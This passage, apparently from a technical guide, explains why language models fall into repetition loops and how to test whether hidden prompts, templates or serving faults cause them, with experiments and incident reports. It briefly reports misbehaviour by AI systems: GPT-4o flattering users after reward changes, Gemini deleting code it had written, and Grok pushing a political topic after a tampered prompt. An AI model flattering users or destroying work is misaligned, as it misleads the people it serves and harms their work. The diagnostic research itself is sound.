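| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

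The most informative rows are those for the OpenThinker3 students and their teacher, QwQ-32B, which looped in 4% of answers. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as rarely, but the smaller student looped in 30%. Cyclic actions in the training text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the student must also have learned that text imperfectly.

Models also generally looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0 on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Only the Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems, apparently because they often got stuck after presenting an answer, and they reached an answer more often on easy problems.

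### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text moves forward 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn. The right way forward depends on the problem, and a weak student may be unable to tell which of *n* possible steps fits, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. If *p* is the share of restatements in the training text, *q*₀ is the student's probability of restating, and *q*ᵢ is its probability of taking forward step *i*, the average training loss is

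−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) Σᵢ log *q*ᵢ

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is smallest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. Restating therefore gets probability *p*, and each of the *n* forward steps gets (1 − *p*)/*n*.

If *p* = 0.3 and the student can't distinguish between five forward steps, each step gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Restating is then the most probable single action, even though the training text moved forward more than twice as often as it restated. Greedy decoding therefore chooses to restate, returns to the same decision, and restates again. With only two possible forward steps, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would move forward, though it would take the wrong step half the time.

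Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the calculation includes no measure of risk. They reproduced it by training a small transformer to navigate a star-shaped map with five paths from the center. In the training examples, the next step was correct with probability 0.7 and a jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model often bounced between the start and the center, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. On a map with shorter paths, the model learned to choose correctly and stopped looping.

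The trace about sorting pairs of letters into words looks similar. The useful next step was to work out which pairings would put the letter G in the last word, but OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a word is formed.

### When the same mistake keeps coming back

A model can also loop while making some progress on each pass. One AIME problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions and the four in even positions must each add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It noted the contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule, and made the same mistake again. It repeated this cycle about five more times.

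Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model tends to make the same errors each time it returns to a decision. To test this without a hard choice, they changed the training examples so that each walk picked one of the five paths with equal probability and started over if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the paths it favored at first usually stayed favored. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the model kept going down the same one or two paths. It reached the goal in 44% of tests, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures they tried.

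The errors seem to be partly learned, though the model may also be copying its own earlier choice. Its second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never took and the model therefore could not have copied, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy looping disappeared when the training walks slightly favored untried paths, which suggests a way to improve the traces that student models learn from.

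Once either kind of loop starts, repetition strengthens it. In the first map experiment, the researchers replaced one in a thousand training examples with a walk that only looped. After this training, the model's probability of jumping back to the start rose from around 0.3 toward 1 as a loop went on.

### Why raising the temperature leaves answers too long

Random sampling gives the forward steps a chance, but it doesn't teach the model which one is right. The example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.14 gives these figures:

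| Temperature | Student restates | Student takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

If every other choice eventually leads back to the same decision, the student at temperature 1 needs about seven attempts on average, and the perfect learner needs 1.4. Both eventually move on, but the student's answer is much longer.

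The map experiments show the same difference. In a version of the hard task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Of the model's walks, 72% reached the goal. In the task with equal paths, where the errors were small, the model averaged 29.6 steps and the perfect learner 29.9. Among the real models, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B at high temperatures.

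A sampler test on a reasoning model therefore needs to measure answer length as well as whether the loops stop. If a higher temperature ends the loops but leaves answers several times longer than a stronger model's, the learned probabilities are probably still at fault. Chen and Wang note that models also repeat lines inside their reasoning and tool calls, so sampler locks and weak penalties can prolong these loops too.

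### Repeated digits and repeated sentences

Duan and colleagues tested models on their LoopBench problems and counted numerical loops separately from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. They ran the open models in the table below at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from 2025, at its default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
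|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before chat and reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Statement loops are clearly more common in models with reasoning training, but numerical loops are about equally common with and without it. This fits the idea that cyclic actions such as restating and rechecking cause looping, because models write out those actions as sentences.

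Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, those zeros would exceed the 500-token threshold for a loop.

Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Much of the disagreement comes from counting statement loops and numerical loops together. In both model families in the table, statement loops became rarer as the models grew. In Qwen3, numerical loops became more common, so the total did not show this improvement.

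Statement loops often follow an impasse. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping traces with 50 normal ones and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the text began to repeat, and that the model's attention concentrated on them. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but the comparison can't establish that, because a model failing at a problem would probably write "Wait" more often anyway.

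### Detecting useless repetition early

Because the reasoning goes in circles before the words repeat, software might catch a loop in advance. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x* based on the model's internal activity, then kept a running total:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning, so only a run of high scores makes the total grow. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal answers.

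The tests used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal answers, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If 5% of answers loop, and the detector catches 76% of them but wrongly flags 28% of the rest, only one in eight flagged answers is actually looping. That may be accurate enough to trigger a closer look, but not to cut an answer off.

Xie and colleagues wait until the repetition has started. They tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under greedy decoding, 57% to 63% of the tokens were in paragraphs that nearly matched an earlier one. Once the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began repeating itself, 96% of the remaining paragraphs were repeats. At temperature 0.6 the figure was 43%, so with some randomness the model often moved on to new text.

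Their software reads the model's internal activity at the end of each paragraph. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row, it cuts the text there and prompts the model to finish. On the same questions under greedy decoding, this shortened the 7B model's answers by more than half, from an average of 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, it shortened them by only 14% and left accuracy at 43.4%.

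The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the conclusion that a simple classifier can recognize repetition from a model's activity. This is a more modest claim than their description of the models as "self-aware" of their repetition. The classifier was less reliable on contest mathematics at temperature 0.6, where it classified 78% of paragraphs correctly, compared with 94% on the science questions.

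### Agents that repeat a failed call

An agent is a model that works by calling tools, such as a calendar or a file editor. Software runs each call and adds the call and its result to the context. If a call fails, the error message should discourage the model from repeating it.

In small models, recording a failed tool call in the context can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test measured the probability of a fixed faulty call, such as one with a missing argument, before and after the failure was recorded in the context. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Greedy decoding would have produced it word for word in 19% of tests, up from none, although nearly all of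 these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. 83% of the effect remained, so most of the harm comes from the call's text being in the context, where the model can copy it. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call inside the message, as many programming tools do, made a repeat slightly more likely.

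He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks using greedy decoding, with up to six steps each.

| After a failed call | Failures that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
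| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep the call but block exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting a failed attempt restores the context that led to the mistake, so greedy decoding makes the same choice again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Software that silently deletes a model's earlier reasoning could cause repetition in a similar way.

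Repeats clearly rose after deletion and fell after blocking, but with only 24 tasks, the other changes in repetition could be chance. Blocking didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run without blocking, the model made the same faulty file-saving call five times. With repeats blocked, it made nearly the same call each time, adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

The effect weakened with size within each model family, and Gumaan did not test anything above 1.7 billion parameters. But larger models also repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash made at least one identical repeat in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering tests when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence first, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. On one of those tests, limiting the search tool to its top result raised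 the step-by-step rate to 66.9%. One repeated call is not an endless loop, and retrying can be sensible after a temporary fault. Still, given these results, it is worth checking how an agent plans and what record it sees of its failures before suspecting tampering.

### Gemini's "I am a disgrace" loop

According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted answers from June to early August 2025 in which the chatbot reproached itself. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes a June case in which Gemini wrote "I have made so many mistakes that I can no longer be trusted" and deleted the code files it had created.

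The best-known example came from a failed coding task. According to PC Gamer, the chatbot called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had already made updates and was still working on a permanent solution. Neither Kilpatrick nor the spokesperson identified the cause in these statements.

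Such an answer follows a familiar pattern. The first part repeats "I am a disgrace to" and ends each line with something bigger, much as a counting sequence repeats its frame and increases the number. When the list runs out of bigger things, the output becomes an exact loop. After the first few lines, copying could account for most of the rest, so the answer need not mean that someone told the model to hate itself.

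This doesn't explain why a model writes the first despairing sentence, but Google's models seem prone to writing one. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured frustration in conversations designed to provoke it. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 27B model reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for models from other developers. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into self-deprecating spirals, but it didn't become incoherent as Gemma sometimes did.

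These conversations used the researchers' own prompts, and anyone can download Gemma and run it without Google's system prompt. A hidden instruction could produce the same words, but so could a long series of failures without one, so the words are weak evidence for either.

### Checks for a reasoning loop

When the full context is available, a good test is to cut the answer just before it starts to repeat and have a larger model continue it. Pipis and colleagues did this with two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, using QwQ-32B as the larger model. They drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge which ones made progress.

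| Where they cut the trace | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Restating how letter pairs form words | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| First contradiction in the divisibility problem | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Final loop in the divisibility problem | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

If the larger model continues without looping where the smaller one loops, the cause is probably in the smaller model's weights, since both had the same text. But the text has to be cut early enough. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B avoided looping from the first two cut points but looped every time from the third, which came after several rounds of confused reasoning. A late cut can therefore make it look as if the prompt would cause any model to loop.

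Changing the difficulty of the task is simpler and also works on a hosted service. An investigator can ask for fewer digits, a smaller puzzle or a shorter list, and sample each version enough times to compare how often the model loops. If the loops disappear on easier versions, that suggests the model couldn't find the next step. Looping just as often on trivial questions suggests a problem with stopping, such as a faulty template or Phi-4's tendency to state an answer over and over.

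Hard problems need more work, so length alone doesn't show that a model is stuck. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) treats reasoning that stays long regardless of difficulty as a warning sign. In its tests, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker wrote short reasoning on easier tests and longer reasoning on advanced mathematics. Under one prompt setting, Qwen3.5-4B wrote very long, repetitive reasoning on the tests where it performed worst. Repeated 4-grams become more common as a text grows, so a long output should be compared with sound answers of similar length.

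Wording can help identify a loop when the text never repeats exactly, as in the endless self-correction that Lazaridis and colleagues call "doom looping". *Know When to Stop* (2026) looks for hedging and abandoned approaches as well as repetition, and cites a finding that "alternatively" was more than four times as common in incorrect reasoning from Nvidia's Nemotron models as in correct reasoning. A correct solution may also change course several times, so the investigator still has to check the later paragraphs for a new case, a new intermediate result or a corrected error. If there is one, the fairest next step is to raise the token limit and see whether the model finishes its answer.

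## Testing whether a hidden prompt is the cause

If a model keeps looping on easy tasks and under sensible sampling settings, its context is worth checking. Users see only part of the context because providers add instructions and remove old messages, usually for ordinary reasons. Finding hidden text is therefore weak evidence that it causes the loops. An investigator has to show that the text makes looping more likely.

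### What can enter or leave the context unseen

Every chat in Anthropic's Claude apps begins with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version applies to some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't affect the API, which developers use to send requests from their own software.

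Providers may also insert text later in a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated November 9, lists six reminders that Anthropic may send to the model, for example when an automatic filter reacts to a message. Anthropic attaches one of them, meant for long conversations, to the user's message. The prompt also includes a note that a user who chose the more capable Claude Fable 5 may have reached Opus 5 instead, because safety filters redirect some queries. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Redirection changes the model and not the prompt, but a user may be unable to tell which has changed.

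API requests can contain added text too. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an extra system prompt for any request that includes tools. This prompt uses 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 under the default setting.

The Claude apps can bring old text into a new chat by building a memory from past conversations, searching those conversations and storing personal preferences. Users can turn these features off. Web search adds text that other people wrote. Anthropic counts search results as input both when the model retrieves them and on later turns, and it estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper. A single retrieved paper can therefore be far longer than everything the user typed.

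Text can also disappear from the model's input. *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's rules for input that is too long for the context window. By default the request fails with an error, but under a setting called "auto" the software drops the oldest items and continues. OpenAI also offers compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter, encrypted summary, so a developer knows that compaction happened but can't check what the summary kept. OpenAI warns that on recent models, a summary made with custom instructions can cause the API to drop later reasoning.

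A developer can easily inspect a downloaded model's chat template by printing the exact tokens, but hosted services usually apply their templates internally.

### What users saw when the hidden change is known

In the best-documented cases, a hidden change altered what the model talked about or how well it worked, and its sentences remained fluent.

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company later removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each one with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7,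 and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Users had complained of worse coding rather than broken text.

A second fault in Claude Code caused behavior closer to a loop. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context, so the model can use its reasons for previous edits and tool calls. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn and keep only the most recent block, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had done anything. Anthropic writes that this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" and led to odd choices of tools.

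That symptom fits Gumaan's experiment with small models, in which deleting a failed tool call made the model much more likely to repeat the call. The case shows that missing history can make an agent repeat its work. It doesn't show that missing history makes text generation fail, because Anthropic did not report endless loops or word salad.

By clearing the reasoning, the bug also stopped the software from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. This side effect was easier to measure than repetitiveness, but the company still took over a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. From March 4 to April 7, a third change reduced the default amount of reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline.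 None of them affected the API.

Outside evidence could show the decline without identifying every cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first. The article also mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still present after Anthropic announced their removal.

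The clearest case of a tampered prompt involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. On May 14, 2025, someone edited its prompt without authorization, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (IT-Online). The company reversed the change and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

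The same subject kept coming up in Grok's replies across separate conversations, but each reply consisted of ordinary sentences rather than a loop. One would expect this from an instruction about content, because the model still has to express the content in words.

### When the prompt gets the blame for training

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced a first fix and said that the original system message had caused unintended behavior. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the old and new system prompts, which another person had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery.

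Willison soon added that, according to OpenAI, the phrase had not caused the flattery and the new prompt was a temporary measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery mainly to changes in training. These included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. It also found that a user's saved memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

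OpenAI's prompt edit reduced much of the harm before the company restored the old model. A new instruction can therefore suppress a problem that the old instruction didn't cause, just as a repetition penalty can stop a loop whatever started it. To show that the old wording was responsible, OpenAI would have had to compare the updated model's answers with and without it.

OpenAI later made this kind of comparison for a harmless habit. Its models had begun mentioning goblins in their metaphors, especially for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added a playful system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the personality as without it.

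The model learned to mention goblins in training, and the Nerdy prompt made the mentions more frequent, so those figures alone would make the prompt look like the cause. When OpenAI tracked the habit during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt. A training reward meant to encourage the personality had favored answers containing creature words, and the habit had spread to other contexts.

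### How ordinary text can break the output

These cases don't rule out a hidden prompt as the cause of a loop, because text in the context can disrupt generation in several ways. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many experiments in which carefully chosen input made a model write far too much or never stop, and similar failures can happen by accident.

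One kind of failure requires a long run of the same token. Models asked to repeat a word many times sometimes drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how models treat the first token in the context. Later tokens usually give that token a disproportionate share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink, which seems to help keep text fluent.

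In Llama 2, many attention heads in the first layer attend more to tokens unlike the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive signal. A few neurons in the next layer then make its internal representation much larger, and this attracts attention in later layers. In a long run of one token, each copy also has little except copies of itself to attend to. The first layer therefore gives the copies nearly the same signal as a first token, and they attract attention that should have gone to other tokens.

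The length of the run matters because an attention head produces a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 copies of a token follow 20 ordinary tokens and all receive equal weight. The ordinary tokens then contribute only 20/1,020 of the average, or about 2%. The rest comes from identical copies, so the result is almost what one copy would give on its own. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows longer, the model's representation of the last copy approaches that of a single token on its own.

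The effect appeared after about 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off certain neurons greatly reduced the abnormal signal, which is good evidence that they produce it. Some words did not produce the effect in Llama 2, and the first layer worked differently in the other models. All four models are several years old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

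System prompts rarely contain a thousand copies of one token. A badly converted document might, for instance if it has a table with long rows of dots, and a model stuck repeating one token could also produce that many. When the repetition ends, the model can switch to unrelated text, which a user might easily mistake for a leaked instruction. In one example, Llama 1 stopped repeating one word and began a fluent passage about the United States in the nineteenth century, which then also began to loop.

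### Tokens that the model barely learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. The vocabulary can therefore contain tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training text. These tokens can lead to invented or garbled answers because the model has learned little about what they stand for. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which inspired the title of *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024).

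Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose internal representations had hardly changed during training. They then gave the model repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be very likely to come next, and checked whether the suspect token's probability stayed below 1%. Such tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. In GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, 200 of 999 candidates stayed below 1%. In GPT-NeoX, only 10 of 993 did, probably in part because its developers built the tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model.

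In the more recent *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classified it as a "glitch token" if the model failed any task. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's were glitch tokens. For the closely related Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Most of the gap probably comes from the broader definition, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. The higher percentages therefore shouldn't be read as the share of tokens likely to break an answer.

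A bad token may most often cause a model to misunderstand the text while still answering fluently. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described an icon library when its name was written "fort awesome" but described a fort-building game when it was written "fortawesome". Their repair replaces a bad token with smaller tokens that spell the same text, and it fixed an average of 85.1% of the failures across ten models.

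If an answer goes wrong whenever a particular username, product code or fragment of a web page appears, an investigator can insert a space or hyphen into the string and rerun the prompt several times. If the answers consistently recover, the original token is a likely cause, because the edit changes the tokens but hardly changes the meaning.

### Faulty templates and demanding formats

If the software applies a chat template from another model, the tokenizer may split an unfamiliar turn marker into ordinary pieces of text or turn it into a token not used in the model's training. Land and Bartolo found untrained special tokens in many models, often because developers had reserved them for later use. They also found that the tokenizers of the Gemma and Yi models wrongly split certain special tokens for web formatting, and Google's Gemma team released a fix.

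Without the right markers, the model may extend the user's question, or finish its own answer and then start again. The software applies the same template to every request, so a serious template fault should cause problems on many prompts, including a simple greeting, whereas ordinary loops tend to cluster on a few difficult prompts. Anyone who runs the model can determine whether the template is at fault by printing the full token sequence and comparing it with the sequence from the developer's own code.

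A well-formed instruction can also raise the risk of loops by asking for a long table, log or JSON file. In Chen and Wang's tests, two models looped far more often in such answers than in prose. If a provider added a hidden instruction to put every answer into a long structured format, loops could become more common even if the prompt contained nothing about repetition. This is perhaps the most plausible way for an ordinary hidden edit to cause loops.

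### Comparing answers with and without the text

The most direct test is to send the same message many times, half with the suspected text and half without. As in a sampler test, everything else must stay the same and the two versions should alternate. Because adding any text changes the context, a third batch with neutral text of the same length is a useful control.

Suppose that a developer suspects a paragraph of formatting instructions. In this invented example, the model loops in 12 of 100 runs with the paragraph and 3 of 100 without it, a difference of 9 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each batch, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

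(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The square root is 0.037, so the interval extends 7.2 points in each direction, from about 2 to 16 points. The paragraph probably increases looping, although the effect could be small. With only 25 runs in each batch and counts of 3 and 1, the interval would run from about −7 to 23 points. That range includes zero, so the test wouldn't show whether the paragraph increases looping.

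Even the larger test wouldn't show that the paragraph caused any particular loop. The model still looped in 3% of runs without it, so roughly a quarter of the loops in the first batch would probably have happened anyway. If the developer guessed at the wording of a hidden prompt, the result only shows that such wording can cause loops, not that the provider used it.

The API makes this test much easier, because developers can write their own system prompt or leave it empty. If the model loops about as often with an empty prompt as it does in the app, there is little reason to blame the app's prompt. If it loops only in the app, the prompt is one possible cause, but the app may also use memory, different sampling settings or a different amount of reasoning. The developer can then add each of these to the API request one at a time, starting with the app's system prompt if it has been published.

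### Removing lines and counting tokens

Once a test shows that the whole prompt matters, removing one line at a time can help identify which part is responsible. Anthropic did this with Claude Code. Testing 40 lines separately at a 5% significance level would produce about two false positives on average even if no line had any effect, so any line that appears to have an effect needs a second test with new samples.

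It can be faster to remove half of the prompt, see whether the problem remains, and keep halving the part that seems responsible. Six rounds are enough to find one bad line among 40. But halving can fail when several lines cause the problem together. Anthropic, for example, says its length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

Developers can also look for unseen text by counting input tokens. Anthropic's *Token counting* gives a count of 14 tokens for a short greeting with a four-word system prompt, and 403 for a question about the weather sent with the description of one tool. The tool prompt that Anthropic adds automatically would explain 286 of the 403, leaving 117 for the question and the tool's description. A count much higher than the visible text and documented additions can explain would be worth investigating.

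Token counts can also reveal missing input. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer noticed that GPT-5.2 seemed to receive only part of a long text. A second person measured 136,958 tokens with automatic truncation off and 72,002 with it on, although the model's stated limit was much higher. Nearly half of the input was apparently dropped without an error. When the tester split the text into two equal parts, nothing was lost, suggesting that the software was shortening any single item longer than about 70,000 tokens.

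A matching token count is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because replacing one sentence with another of the same length would leave the total unchanged. Anthropic describes its counts as estimates that may include tokens it adds itself, and a provider could also leave its additions out of the count. Comparing counts across models can also mislead, since Anthropic's newer tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens than its predecessor from the same text.

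### What the model's own explanation is worth

Many people respond to a strange answer by asking the chatbot whether someone has changed its instructions. A model can't compare its current system prompt with earlier ones, because it can use only what it learned in training and what is in the current context, and neither contains a record of those earlier prompts.

Even the basic facts a model gives about itself often come from the prompt. Anthropic's November prompt includes the version of Claude the user has selected and describes events in June and July 2026 that Claude has information about "only from this notice". When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 which model it was through the API, where the app's prompt doesn't apply, it answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but didn't name the version. He considers asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea".

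The question also influences the answer. When a user sees strange text and asks "Did someone tamper with you?", the context contains both the text and the suggestion of tampering. A fluent admission of tampering is a natural continuation of that context, even if there was no hidden edit. A denial is equally weak evidence, because the model may have no information about the change or may have instructions not to discuss its prompt.

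A model can still provide useful leads when it reproduces specific wording. If several new chats independently return the same long instruction, it is more likely to be real, particularly if the user hasn't suggested any of it. An investigator can then test that wording through the API. But finding the wording doesn't establish that it caused the problem. In the GPT-4o case, people had both the old and new prompts and could see exactly what had changed, yet the phrase they suspected was not the cause.

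### Why a loop says little about the prompt

A loop is evidence for a hidden prompt only to the extent that loops are more common with the prompt than without it. Take the invented rates of 12% and 3% again, and suppose that before seeing any output, there was a 1% chance that the provider had recently added such a paragraph. After one loop, the chance is

0.01 × 0.12 / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 0.039

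If the edit makes loops four times as common, which is a generous assumption, a loop raises the probability of the edit from 1% to about 4%. A loop provides no evidence of an edit that doesn't affect looping.

The starting figure of 1% is also invented. Providers edit their prompts often, which might suggest a higher figure, but most published edits are unrelated to repetition. Willison compared two versions of Anthropic's prompt and found a new section about disordered eating and a new safeguard against attempts to force a yes or no on controversial questions. A prompt may well have changed last week without causing today's loop. Ordinary causes such as greedy decoding, hard reasoning problems, long lists and server faults like the one behind ChatGPT's incoherent answers in February 2024 are common.

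The content of an output can be much better evidence of a hidden prompt than repetition. Grok's replies pointed to an instruction because they raised the same political subject in unrelated conversations. In Perplexity's answer about the South China Sea, the passage on how to handle a sensitive question is a more useful clue than the repeated text around it. If many users notice the same new habit on the same day, that is also evidence of a hidden prompt, although a new model or a server fault can cause a sudden change too. A strange recurring subject can also come from training, as the goblins did.

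### Testing without API access

Someone with access only to the chat interface can still run part of the comparison by turning off memory, custom instructions and web search, opening a new chat, and resending the original message. If the failure depends on the earlier conversation, they need to reproduce that conversation too. Running the test 20 times with these features on and 20 times with them off will reveal only a large effect, such as 10 loops against 2, but that may be enough to implicate a saved memory or a retrieved page.

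It also helps to try the message on another person's account. If the model loops there about as often, the first user's saved memory and preferences are probably not the cause. The two accounts may still share a system prompt, so this test can't show whether the loop comes from that prompt, the trained weights or the serving software.

Published prompts are useful for checking dates, but an unpublished version may have changed even if the public one didn't. Users usually can't confirm which model answered, either. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a forum thread from September 2026, a user who suspected that OpenAI was sending requests to a weaker model acknowledged that this couldn't be checked from an ordinary account.

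An ordinary user can therefore show that a failure is repeatable, that it depends on something they control, or that a normal visible message can trigger it on several accounts. They generally can't prove or rule out that the provider changed the prompt. A careful record can still help people with access to the logs. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults in Claude Code because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

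## Checking the software and hardware that run the model

A model with correct weights and an unchanged prompt can still produce nonsense if the computation goes wrong. In a hosted service, a router sends each request to a server, where small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on specialized chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A sampler then picks the next token from the results. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company splits its Claude models across tens of chips, so the sampler has to combine data from many chips to rank the candidate tokens.

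### When the best token goes missing

Suppose a model has written "Paris is the capital of" and a fault removes the most probable next token. This example uses invented probabilities, a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff.

| Next token | Normal probability | Probability without "France" |
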